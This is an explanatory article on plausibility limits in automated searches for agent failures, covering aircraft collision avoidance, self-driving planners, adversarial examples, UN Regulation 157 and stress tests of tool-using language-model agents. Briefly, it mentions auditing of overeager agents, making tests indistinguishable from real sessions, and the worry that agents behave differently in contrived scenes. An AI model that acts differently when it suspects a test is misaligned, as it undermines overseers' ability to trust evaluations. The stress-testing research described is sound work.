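# Plausibility limits in automated searches for agent failures

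## How a failure search works and why it drifts to impossible situations

An automated failure search is a program that looks for situations in which an AI agent goes wrong. The agent may steer a car, advise pilots on avoiding a collision, play a game, or be a language model that uses tools, for example to look up orders and pay out refunds for a shop. Aviation researchers were running such searches by 2015, and language-model agents are a more recent target. An agent can meet far too many situations to test one by one, and the worst failures are often rare, so a search may find failures early that would take years to appear in ordinary use. But a program that looks only for failure often returns situations that could never occur, such as a shop database whose records break the database's own rules. Engineers respond with plausibility limits, which are any devices that keep the search to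 situations that could occur in use, though they disagree about how much these limits help.

The agent under test is the system whose failures the search looks for. Its environment is everything it deals with while it works, which for the refund agent means the customer, the order database, and the tools that read and change the database. A configuration is one complete setting of everything the search may alter in that environment, including the starting records, the customer's messages and the tools' replies. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way for game and flight agents, whose adjustable settings include obstacle layout, friction and visibility.

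### The search loop

A failure search repeats the same loop for any agent. It proposes a configuration, runs the agent there, usually in a simulator or a copy of the real software, and scores the outcome. It then uses the score to choose the next configuration, and continues until the budget runs out. Software testers call one common version of this fuzzing. *FLARE* (2026), which applies fuzzing to groups of cooperating language-model agents, describes the classic procedure: pick an input from a stock of earlier ones, alter it, run the system on the result, and update the stock.

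The simplest score is the failure rate f(e), the share of runs in which the agent fails in configuration e. But a competent agent succeeds almost everywhere, so f(e) is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Testers often give credit for near misses instead. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, search for collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. When a run ends without a collision, their score includes the final distance between the two. Early in the search, this moves the pedestrian towards the car, so the search finds collisions sooner.

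*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in language-model agents. It starts from a benchmark task that the agent has already failed once, such as one set in a simulated shop or at a bank's support desk. A language model then builds a new test around the same question, with a working environment, an instruction, a checker that returns success or failure, and a reference solution. The program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and a do-nothing run, which must fail. A separate model reads the whole test for defects. After these checks, the agent attempts the task three times per environment.

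For each failure, a language model writes down what the agent did wrong and which condition triggered the error, and the next proposals build on that explanation. The program then creates three "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject matter, the data or the output format. If the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, the program attributes it to the agent rather than the task.

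Huang and colleagues ran this on 22 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that manages the model's context and the course of a run, and collected 1,244 failures. Of the 119 explanations that reached the sibling stage, 48 recurred in no sibling, 20 met the two-thirds standard, and 25 had too few siblings to judge. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a recurring problem, even when the test behind it was sound.

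Other searches vary the loop. In Petri, an auditing tool, one language model acts out a scenario for another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes how this auditor model builds the scene turn by turn and can normally roll the conversation back to try a different approach, so it proposes new attempts within a single conversation. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests agents that store facts between conversations. The program rewords a request or changes one stored fact, checks that the change is valid, and keeps the altered case if it led the agent to retrieve something new. It records failures but leaves them out of the score that decides what to try next. On the same budget, it still found more distinct failures than the other search methods in the comparison. This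 exception matters because the drift to impossible situations comes mostly from the score.

### Why the search leaves the real region

Most of the configurations a program could write for an agent are nonsense. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this share. They generate tasks for customer-service agents by first drawing the sequence of tools a task will require. A language model then labels each sequence by whether it could arise in a realistic scenario. A typical rejected sequence changes a reservation after cancelling it. When they drew tools uniformly at random for an airline desk, 6.7% of the sequences passed. Starting from the sequences in existing tasks raised the share to 16.7%, and a sampler that had learned from the labels over 3,000 rounds reached 86.7%.

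All three percentages are multiples of 1/30, which suggests small samples, and a model assigned the labels, so the exact share is not very reliable. Still, if an agent failed equally often inside and outside a region of roughly 7%, about fourteen of every fifteen failures would lie outside it.

Agents probably also fail more often in some situations than in others. Their makers build and train them for real situations, so the failure rate tends to be higher in situations they weren't designed for, and a search that moves towards higher f(e) moves out of the real region.

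Mehta and colleagues' results include an extreme case of this. In one of their test domains, the agent must cross a grid without stepping on lava. They spread 10,000 configurations evenly over the possible settings and had an independent planner check which ones any agent could complete. On average, the planner found no solution for 6,815 of them. The settings ranged from no lava to nothing but lava, which helps explain the high number. The agent with an accurate model of the grid failed on those configurations and on none of the rest. Mehta and colleagues were not maximising failure, but a search that did so with this agent would have found only grids with no solution. The size of the problem depends on the domain and on the ranges the tester allows. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the same procedure gave only about 25 configurations in 10,000 without a solution.

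The score f(e) is the same for a configuration that happens daily and one that cannot happen, provided the agent fails equally often in both, so it does not steer the search away from impossible situations. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) criticize traditional falsification, the engineering term for a search for any failure at all, for ignoring how probable the failures are. Rewarding near misses makes the drift worse. If the reward depends only on a short final distance between pedestrian and car, the best-scoring pedestrian is one who chases the car, so Koren and colleagues have to add a separate penalty for unusual movements.

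The loop also compounds the error because each round starts from the worst cases of the previous round, and a configuration derived from an impossible one is usually impossible too. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe. If that failure is impossible, the search can use its whole budget on it.

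A check between proposing and running a test catches some of this. Over 1,451 rounds of test building in ProbeAgent, the control runs rejected 349 candidates and the reviewing model rejected another 638, together about two thirds of the total. Several of the defects would have looked like agent failures. In 255 rounds the checker demanded something that the instruction had not mentioned, and in 220 the instruction left out a rule that the agent needed. Some bad tests still got through. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. More importantly, these checks establish only that a test is sound, and a sound test can still describe a shop that could not exist.

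### Possible, plausible, probable, solvable, realistic

People who argue about impossible tests tend to use several words interchangeably, though the words mean different things. One example is enough to show the differences. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, the speed in Koren and colleagues' simulation, and a pedestrian waits near the kerb.

A configuration is *possible* if neither physics nor the system's design rules it out, and *plausible* if someone who knows the domain would believe it. A man in a diving suit crossing the road backwards is possible but not very plausible. Simulators produce situations that look plausible but are impossible. For example, a pedestrian who goes from standing still to five metres per second within a tenth of a second looks on screen like someone darting into the road, but human legs cannot produce that acceleration, which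 is about five times that of gravity.

A configuration is *probable*, in the sense needed here, if it has a stated chance of occurring, however small. Stating that chance takes a probability model, which can come from experts or from recorded data, as Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* explains. A pedestrian on a type of scooter that went on sale last week is easy to believe in, yet nobody can state the chance of meeting one. Now suppose that, according to the logs, the car's camera mistakes a life-size photograph on the side of a bus for a person once in two thousand crossings. The chance of this error is known, although an engineer who had never seen the logs might well have dismissed it. The difference between possible and probable also affects what testers look for. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that where engineers cannot eliminate failures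 completely, as in driving, they need to find out which failures are most likely as well as whether a failure can occur.

A configuration is *solvable* if some agent could succeed in it. Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind a van, five metres in front of the car, on a street too narrow for swerving. This is possible and plausible, and based on accident records its probability on some streets would be well above zero. But it isn't solvable, because a car at that speed needs nearly eight metres to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction time. It would be a mistake to count the collision as a failure of the agent's braking, though a tester may still want to learn that the car should enter such streets more slowly.

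Tests of language-model agents can become unsolvable by accident. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a language model plays the customer. Annotators found that in 4 of 194 conversations, the customer made a mistake, such as inventing verification details, that could have kept even a correct agent from succeeding.

*Realistic* applies to the test and its record. A test of an everyday crossing that any driver could handle is unrealistic if a label reading "test pedestrian 1" floats above the man's head. For language-model agents, the realism win rate measures this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes one version, in which a judge compares a test transcript with a real one and the rate is how often the judge mistakes the test for the real one. A judge who could not tell them apart would do so about half the time. The comparison set was 30 real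 sessions, ten of which included misbehaviour so that misbehaviour alone would not give a test away.

### The problem in one line, and four limited forms

Without any limit, the search problem is to maximise f(e) over every configuration e that the program can propose. The solution is the unconstrained worst case. Each plausibility limit alters that line in one place:

- Probability weight: maximise p(e) × f(e), where p(e) is the probability that e occurs in use.
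- Distance bound: maximise f(e) subject to d(e, e₀) ≤ ε, where e₀ is a configuration that someone has observed, d measures how far e departs from it, and ε is the cap.
- Domain rules: maximise f(e) subject to e satisfying every rule on a list, such as a vehicle's maximum braking.
- Plausibility rating: maximise f(e) subject to r(e) ≥ τ, where r(e) is a believability score from a person or a model and τ is the minimum.

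In the weighted form, p(e) often comes from a generative prior, a probability model of configurations that is usually learned from recorded ones. The less probable a configuration is, the more the weight counts against it. The other forms set a fixed limit and rank the configurations within it by f(e) alone, so the search tends to end up at the limit the tester chose.

The weighted form closely resembles adaptive stress testing, the method described by Koren and colleagues, which searches for the most probable path through a simulator that ends in a failure. If f(e) can only be 0 or 1, the two problems are the same, because p(e) × f(e) equals p(e) wherever the agent fails and zero everywhere else, so the largest product belongs to the most probable failure.

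The program gives each simulated step a penalty that grows as the step becomes less probable, roughly the negative logarithm of its probability, and adds a very large penalty if the path ends without a failure. Probabilities along a path multiply and their logarithms add, so among failing paths, the smallest total penalty belongs to the most probable one. Because of the large penalty, even a very improbable failure scores better than any path without one, so if the agent is safe in every ordinary situation, the search will return an outlandish failure, along with its tiny probability.

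### A refund agent with four configurations

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop and its numbers are invented, but researchers already simulate similar settings. The retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, according to *CAST* (2026), and its tasks include returns and exchanges. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) imitates network timeouts by making tool calls fail at random, with a probability of up to 0.3. It finds that even a probability of 0.1 noticeably lowers performance.

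The invented agent is a language model that reads a customer's request, looks up the order and calls a refund tool. It fails if it pays the wrong person, pays twice, or does not pay a refund that is due. A search found four configurations. In the table, p is the share of refund requests in which the configuration occurs, and f is the share of runs with that configuration in which the agent fails.

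| Configuration | p | f | p × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool times out once | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Two customers share a name | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.0016 |
| The tool reports success with the date 31 February | 0.0000001 | 0.95 | 0.000000095 |
| The records break the database's own schema | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A schema is the set of rules that a database enforces on its records, for instance that every order must belong to a customer. The database rejects records that break these rules, so the broken records are impossible and their p is zero. A search that maximises f still picks them, because no other configuration has a failure rate of 1. Maximising p × f instead leads the search to pick the shared name.

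The product is the share of all refund requests that fail because of that configuration. Shared names cause 1,600 failures per million requests and timeouts cause 1,000. The 31 February reply causes about one failure in ten million requests.

An error in p can change which failure the weighted search ranks first. If shared names appeared in fewer than 0.0025 of requests instead of 0.004, the timeout would rank first, and a shop could easily misjudge the figure by that much. The 31 February reply is very unlikely to rank first through such an error, because its probability would have to be nearly 17,000 times higher.

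The failure rates are uncertain too, because the search estimates them from a handful of runs. With three runs per configuration, as in ProbeAgent, the timeout would cause no failures about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), while the broken records would cause a failure in all three runs. Short searches therefore favour extreme configurations regardless of the choice between f and p × f.

Domain rules also change the answer. If the tester requires every record to satisfy the schema, that rules out the broken records, and a search that maximises f picks the 31 February reply, which scores 0.95. Adding a rule that every date must exist on the calendar removes that reply and leaves the shared name. But the calendar rule is false of this shop, because its refund tool does send such a date about once in ten million requests.

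## The case for counting only failures that could occur

The search that maximised f(e) for the refund agent converged on order records that the shop's database would reject. Some testers accept that the agent fails on such records, but they would leave these failures out of its score and spend no time fixing them.

The main argument for counting only failures that could occur is that the space of configurations is so large that every agent fails somewhere in it, so finding one failure mostly confirms what the tester already knew. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about image classifiers and similar models. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. For many problems, the paper says, "the existence of non-zero test error implies the existence of adversarial examples",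 provided the attacker is powerful enough. On one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs wrong.

Suppose one agent fails in one configuration in a hundred and another in one in 100 million. Random sampling has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in the better agent within 300 million tries, and a guided search would probably need far fewer. Finding that a failure exists therefore doesn't distinguish the two agents. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know how often each fails in the situations it will meet. A single failure does refute a claim that an agent never fails, but few makers of driving systems or language-model agents could seriously make that claim.

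Repair time is also limited. If the shop can fix only one fault this month, fixing the shared names would prevent far more failures than fixing the 31 February reply. Some repairs also make the agent worse at its ordinary work. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image classifier and one trained to resist small malicious changes. The trained model is the better choice only if such attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Its accuracy gain under attack is about thirteen times its accuracy loss otherwise, but the training still does more harm than good in a system that is rarely attacked.

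Finally, some failures are not evidence of a flaw in the agent because no agent could have avoided them. Examples include a car hitting a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead and an agent failing to cross a lava grid with no safe path. A search can screen these out by checking that a scenario is solvable before counting a failure. Some testers also worry that agents behave differently in contrived scenes, which would make failures there misleading even when the scene is solvable.

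### Attackers nobody has met

Gilmer and colleagues criticised the rules that, on their reading, well over fifty papers on defences against adversarial examples had followed. The attacker receives an image drawn at random, may change it slightly, up to a cap ε on some mathematical measure of the change, and wins if the classifier then mislabels it. This is a distance bound, with the original image as e₀. These searches therefore already had a limit, but Gilmer and colleagues objected that it matched no attacker anyone could identify. They describe the result as "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

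The most common example in those papers was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can just put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which is more reliable and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Other examples were also unconvincing. A forger who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque gains little, because the bank will reverse the payment once a teller looks at the cheque. A driver who alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera mainly causes a person to review the photograph. Malware writers can rewrite a whole program as long as it still does its damage, so they do not start from a random malicious file and change it as little as possible.

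Gilmer and colleagues then sorted attackers by what they are free to supply, and looked for a real case of each.

| What the attacker may supply | Case that Gilmer and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | None |
| Any change that preserves the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a camera and a guard |
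| Any input that carries a given payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of the realistic attackers in this table have more freedom than the standard rules allowed, so requiring failures to be realistic can widen a search as well as narrow it. To show how much the narrow rules missed, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, but it failed every time when they altered the background without limit and left the digit readable. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

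Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security benefit to name at least one real system under threat and to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and freedom of action. Researchers should also state whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and which inputs the system will receive in use. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs, they should explain why that is tolerable. Many of the defences in the survey did raise it, which helps the simplest attacker, who changes nothing and waits for an ordinary mistake. Research with no specific attacker in mind could still go ahead as basic work on machine learning. They grant that a mistake an attacker had to search for is still a mistake, and that developers should remove it if they can.

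Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of it. He points out that a failure can be extremely rare among all inputs and still be easy for an attacker to find. One well-known method of altering images produces errors that random sampling would almost never find, yet it succeeds against most undefended models. In the refund example, the weight p(e) would rise above one in ten million if a customer learned how to trigger the 31 February reply. An estimate of which failures could occur has to include those that people would cause on purpose, and ordinary logs may not show these until somebody tries.

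Some later tests of language-model agents meet part of the 2018 request, though it may not have influenced them. The timeouts in *AgentCE-Bench* and the real sessions in the audits of overeager agents both base a test on something that happens in use. Driving regulators have gone further by writing the standard into law.

### A careful driver as the yardstick

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself within its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its central rule reads: "The activated system shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable." "Reasonably foreseeable" acts as a plausibility limit. "Preventable" is a stricter condition than "solvable", because it covers only collisions a careful human could have avoided, and some machine might avoid more. *A Review of Conceptualizations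 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) observes that the wording accepts some remaining risk.

An annex to the regulation applies the test to cases where another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. It separates preventable cases from unpreventable ones "based on the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver", and it offers two models of that driver.

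The driver in the first model can only brake. In a cut-in, they notice the other car once its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which is as far as cars normally wander. They treat the move as dangerous if a collision is less than two seconds away. They need 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

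Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in, holding its speed. The gap closes at about 5.6 metres per second. The driver in the model takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, during which the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres, and it shrinks by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about ten metres when the other car leaves its normal path. If the automated car crashes when the gap is twelve metres, the collision was preventable and counts against the system, whereas with a gap of eight metres the driver in the model would have crashed too.

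In the second model, the driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The driver continuously checks whether the other car will move into the path and whether the gap is safe at the current speeds. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the driver brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared when the danger is moderate and up to 6 when it is critical. This braking is weaker than the first driver's, but in the same cut-in with a gap of nine metres, the second driver just avoids the collision and the first does not, because the second starts braking 0.4 seconds sooner and saves about 2.2 metres.

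The regulation lets testers take guidance from either model, so the same crash can be preventable under one but not the other. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) similarly reports that its results depend on how testers describe a scenario in numbers, on the driver model and on the criteria for passing.

Two other passages can require automated systems to do better than a human driver. Under the annex, automated systems should prevent some collisions that it classes as unpreventable for people. The main text adds, without mentioning foreseeability, that the system must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. A manufacturer whose car had time to stop could hardly excuse a crash by calling the situation unforeseeable. In this respect the regulation is stricter than the view that only foreseeable failures count.

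Regulation 157 applies when a manufacturer seeks approval for a vehicle. The guidance in ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) applies earlier, during product development. It describes a process for using test scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving, on limited-access highways only. Its scope clause, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, excludes safety problems that involve misuse, the interface with the driver, or cybersecurity. It therefore excludes much of what worried Gilmer and colleagues, who wrote about people who set out to fool a system.

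### Who does the foreseeing

One objection is that what counts as "foreseeable" depends on who is judging. The regulation's list of definitions does not include the term. Its drafters list a load falling from a truck among the events that should prompt the car to hand control back to the driver. A different committee might have thought of other events, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to identify only a few.

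Data can narrow the disagreement. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes two data-driven ways to set the range of foreseeable conditions, such as how abruptly another car might cut in. But someone must choose how unusual a case can be and still count as foreseeable, and the right threshold remains an open question.

Governments also publish lists of scenarios. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, explains what these lists contribute to a safety demonstration. It describes the aim of European and UN rules as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations. The quality of such a list depends on its writers' imagination and the records they use, but anyone can read it and point out what is missing.

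The best reply to the objection is that critics can dispute a written standard but not a tester's private sense of what is believable. The record of Regulation 157 supports this. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h. Meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* show that in September 2020 Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h and other governments offered technical comments. The version in force from January 2023 allows that speed. The description of the human driver also changed, from "skilled and attentive" in the 2021 text to "competent and careful".

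The argument continued over the rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited the American public to respond to a draft. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Manufacturers must instead build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for an authority to review, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

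How to apply the human comparison is still in dispute. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the level of a competent and careful driver. A fuller draft, also on GlobalAutoRegs, adds that no approach is presumed better than another.

This flexibility weakens the reply somewhat. Any traffic researcher can compare a reaction time of 0.75 seconds with measured ones and object if it looks too generous. When each manufacturer works out its own standard, outsiders have less to check and depend more on the authority that reviews it. The new rules do require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release, so a collision that no committee thought of can enter the record. It would then be hard to call the next one of its kind unforeseeable, but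 this correction comes only after a crash.

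## Searching under a probability model of environments

A rule about "reasonably foreseeable" collisions requires someone to decide how unusual an event can be and still count. A probability model of the environment helps with this decision by assigning each configuration a likelihood. The search can then avoid situations that the model rates as nearly impossible and rank the failures it finds, so engineers see the most probable one first. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the model. Models for aircraft are built from radar records, those for cars are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and those for prompts are language models.

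### The most probable path to a failure

Ritchie Lee and others introduced adaptive stress testing for aircraft in 2015. It works in a simulator that advances in short steps. At each step the search picks a disturbance, which can be anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The agent under test responds by its own rules, and the search has no control over it. A probability model p(x | s) gives the chance of disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances at different steps are otherwise independent, so the chance of a whole path is the product of the chances of its steps. The search problem is to

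maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the path ends in a failure.

Lee and colleagues solve it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the largest total reward. The reward has three parts:

- Each ordinary step earns log p(x | s), which falls as the disturbance becomes less probable.
- A path that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus.
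- A path that ends without a failure loses points equal to the miss distance, for example how far apart two aircraft were at their closest.

The path with the largest sum of logs is also the most probable one, because log a + log b = log (a × b) and larger numbers have larger logarithms. Here is an invented example with a pedestrian at a crosswalk and three steps, using natural logarithms:

| Path | Chance of each step | Product | Sum of logs |
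|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates, steps out, speeds up: collision | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Waits, waits, leaps: collision | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.00081 | −7.12 |
| Waits throughout: no collision | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 |

The search ranks the collision with the hesitating pedestrian above the other collision, but the pedestrian who never leaves the kerb has the highest sum, 4.29 points above that collision. If the bonus and the miss penalty together come to less than 4.29, the search returns a path with no failure. Testers therefore make the two together very large, and Koren and colleagues set the penalty to infinity in their aircraft example. The bonus is the same for every failure, however severe.

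Small changes to the step reward can also change the result of the search. In their crosswalk scenario, Koren and colleagues penalize each pedestrian movement by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far it lies from the average in units of the normal spread. Suppose that movements follow a bell curve and a path has four steps. A path with one movement four units from the average and three average movements gets a total penalty of 4, and so does a path with four movements of one unit each. But the log-probability of a bell curve falls with half the square of the distance, so penalties based on log-probability would be 8 for the first path and 2 for the second. The reward scores the two paths equally although the first is about 400 times less probable.

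Lee and colleagues received the aviation software as a compiled program that hid its internal state. Their search therefore chose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the random values that come next. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there. Monte Carlo tree search selects where to return by building a tree of partial paths and favoring branches that scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Every seed draws its disturbance from the probability model, so the search cannot produce a disturbance that the model rules out.

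### What it found in aircraft encounters

The agent under test was a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold level when another aircraft comes too close. The US aviation regulator was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

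Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft. A statistical model fitted to radar data from the whole US airspace supplied the starting positions and the probability of each manoeuvre. The simulated pilots always obeyed the collision avoidance system, five seconds after its first instruction and three seconds after later ones, and the sensors had no noise. The search could therefore vary little besides how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

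The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Random simulation, given the same time on the same laptop, found none. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. In some, a pilot flew against the instruction during the delay. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated up or down towards the second aircraft. The other 82 encounters show little, because the search may have missed a failure or there may have been none to find.

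One altitude-crossing encounter had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density depends on the units and on the number of variables in the path, so this figure is not the probability of the encounter. It can rank similar encounters, but an airline cannot use it to estimate how many to expect in a year.

With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Lee and colleagues placed these aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, instead of taking their starting positions from radar. In several cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system directed all three to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in without gaining any separation. The developers of both ACAS X and TCAS already knew of this fault and were working on it. The failure that mattered most to the developers may have come from the less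 realistic of the two sets of starting positions.

Another experiment searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Two simulators ran side by side on the same seeds, and the reward favoured a failure in one and safety in the other. The search kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a failure of ACAS X alone. When the roles were reversed, 39 ended in a failure of TCAS alone. The difference agrees with earlier random simulations, in which ACAS X was also the safer system. The design also helps with solvability, because when one system comes through an encounter safely, the other's failure is hard to blame on an encounter that nobody could survive.

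The search still found some doubtful cases under the probability model. In one failure of ACAS X, the aircraft began by flying away from each other while turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues could not explain how they would have got there. The objective multiplies the probabilities of the disturbances but leaves out the probability of the starting position, so an unlikely start does not lower a failure's score. Lee and colleagues also judged the sudden vertical manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted. Real pilots receive a warning about nearby traffic before any instruction, and the simulator left this warning out. More radar data would not have fixed that omission.

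Even a correctly ranked failure may not be worth fixing. The developers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then have alerted pilots more often in ordinary flight.

Koren and colleagues also recommend looking for the most probable failure because its probability is an upper bound on that of any other failure. The bound holds only if the search found the most probable failure, and they warn that it can get stuck on a good answer that isn't the best. The bound also gives little information about the total probability of failure. If the most probable failure has a one-in-a-million chance and a thousand others are nearly as likely, the system fails about once in a thousand runs.

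### A prior learned from recorded traffic

The aviation researchers used radar data to model how individual pilots fly. Traffic is harder to model because drivers react to each other and to the road. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to model traffic for their method, STRIVE. The method tests a planner, the part of a self-driving system that predicts what other vehicles will do and chooses the car's path. The experiments assume that the planner perceives its surroundings perfectly.

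The network learned from eight-second scenes cut from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. It represents each vehicle's possible future as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. One part of the network uses the map and the previous two seconds of traffic to assign a bell curve, called the prior, to each vehicle's latent vector. Another part, the decoder, turns the vectors into six seconds of movement. The decoder outputs only accelerations, and a simple model of how a wheeled vehicle steers converts them into a path. Even an improbable vector therefore produces a path that a vehicle could drive.

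The search starts from a recorded scene, keeps the first two seconds fixed, and adjusts the latent vectors of all the other vehicles to reduce a sum of four terms:

- the distance between the planner's car and the vehicles closest to hitting it;
- the improbability of the vectors under the prior;
- the distance of the vectors from those of the recorded scene;
- collisions of the other vehicles with each other or with areas off the road.

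The distance term gives the most weight to whichever vehicle is nearest to a collision, so the attacker can change as the search proceeds. The search cannot access the planner's internal workings, so it uses the traffic model to approximate the planner and corrects this approximation against the real planner in each round. Searching a scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

The recorded traffic contained no collisions, so under a strong prior penalty the vehicles hardly ever hit the planner. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty almost to zero for the vehicle most likely to cause the crash, and they relax its tie to the recorded scene in the same way. The other vehicles remain fully constrained, but this one is limited mainly by the steering model. As a result, the prior does little to constrain the vehicle whose behaviour matters most for judging the crash.

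After a crash, the program checks whether the scene has a solution. It keeps the other vehicles on their paths and adjusts the planner's latent vector to find a path that avoids the collision. If it finds none, Rempe and colleagues discard the scene. This removes cases such as a car squeezed between several others. The check can pass crashes that the careful driver in UN Regulation 157 could not avoid, because the solution search knows the whole scene in advance and needs no reaction time. It can also reject avoidable crashes, because it looks only for solutions that stay probable under the prior, and these may not include a violent swerve that would have saved the car.

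Rempe and colleagues tested two planners, starting from 1,200 recorded scenes and keeping fewer than 500 that looked promising. A rule-based planner that reacts to traffic crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes as recorded, and the program found a solution for 86.8% of the crashes. The other planner, which replayed the recorded drive without reacting, crashed in 43.7% of its scenes, and the program found solutions for 82.4% of those crashes.

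To see what the prior contributed, they also ran a search without it. In that search, one attacker chosen in advance could accelerate and steer, subject to the steering model and some penalties. They compared the two searches on scenes where both caused a crash with the replaying planner.

| | Search without the prior | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Attacker left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
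| Program found a solution | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The prior in STRIVE halved the attacker's acceleration, and more of the crashes were avoidable, but attackers still left the road in about one scene in nine. Rempe and colleagues also report that STRIVE's attackers are much more probable under the traffic model. This is weak evidence of plausibility because the search partly optimises for that probability.

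Head-on collisions were the most common kind of crash, which pointed to the rule-based planner's inability to change lanes. Rempe and colleagues then adjusted the planner's settings, such as its maximum speed, and measured collisions on held-out scenes. With settings tuned on ordinary scenes, the planner crashed in 4.6% of ordinary scenes and 68.6% of difficult ones. Adding the generated scenes to the tuning data cut the collision rate to 51.4% in difficult scenes but raised it to 6.0% in ordinary ones, so even realistic failures can make an agent worse at its ordinary work if developers simply mix them into the tuning data. When they instead gave the planner separate settings for dangerous moments and a learned switch between the two sets, it crashed in 54.3% of difficult scenes and the rate in ordinary scenes returned to 4.6%.

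### Diffusion models and the cost of more collisions

Many newer traffic generators use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise that developers have added to recorded trajectories. To generate a new scene, the network starts from noise and removes it over several steps. During these steps, a tester can nudge the trajectories towards a goal, such as a collision. This nudging, called guidance, requires no retraining.

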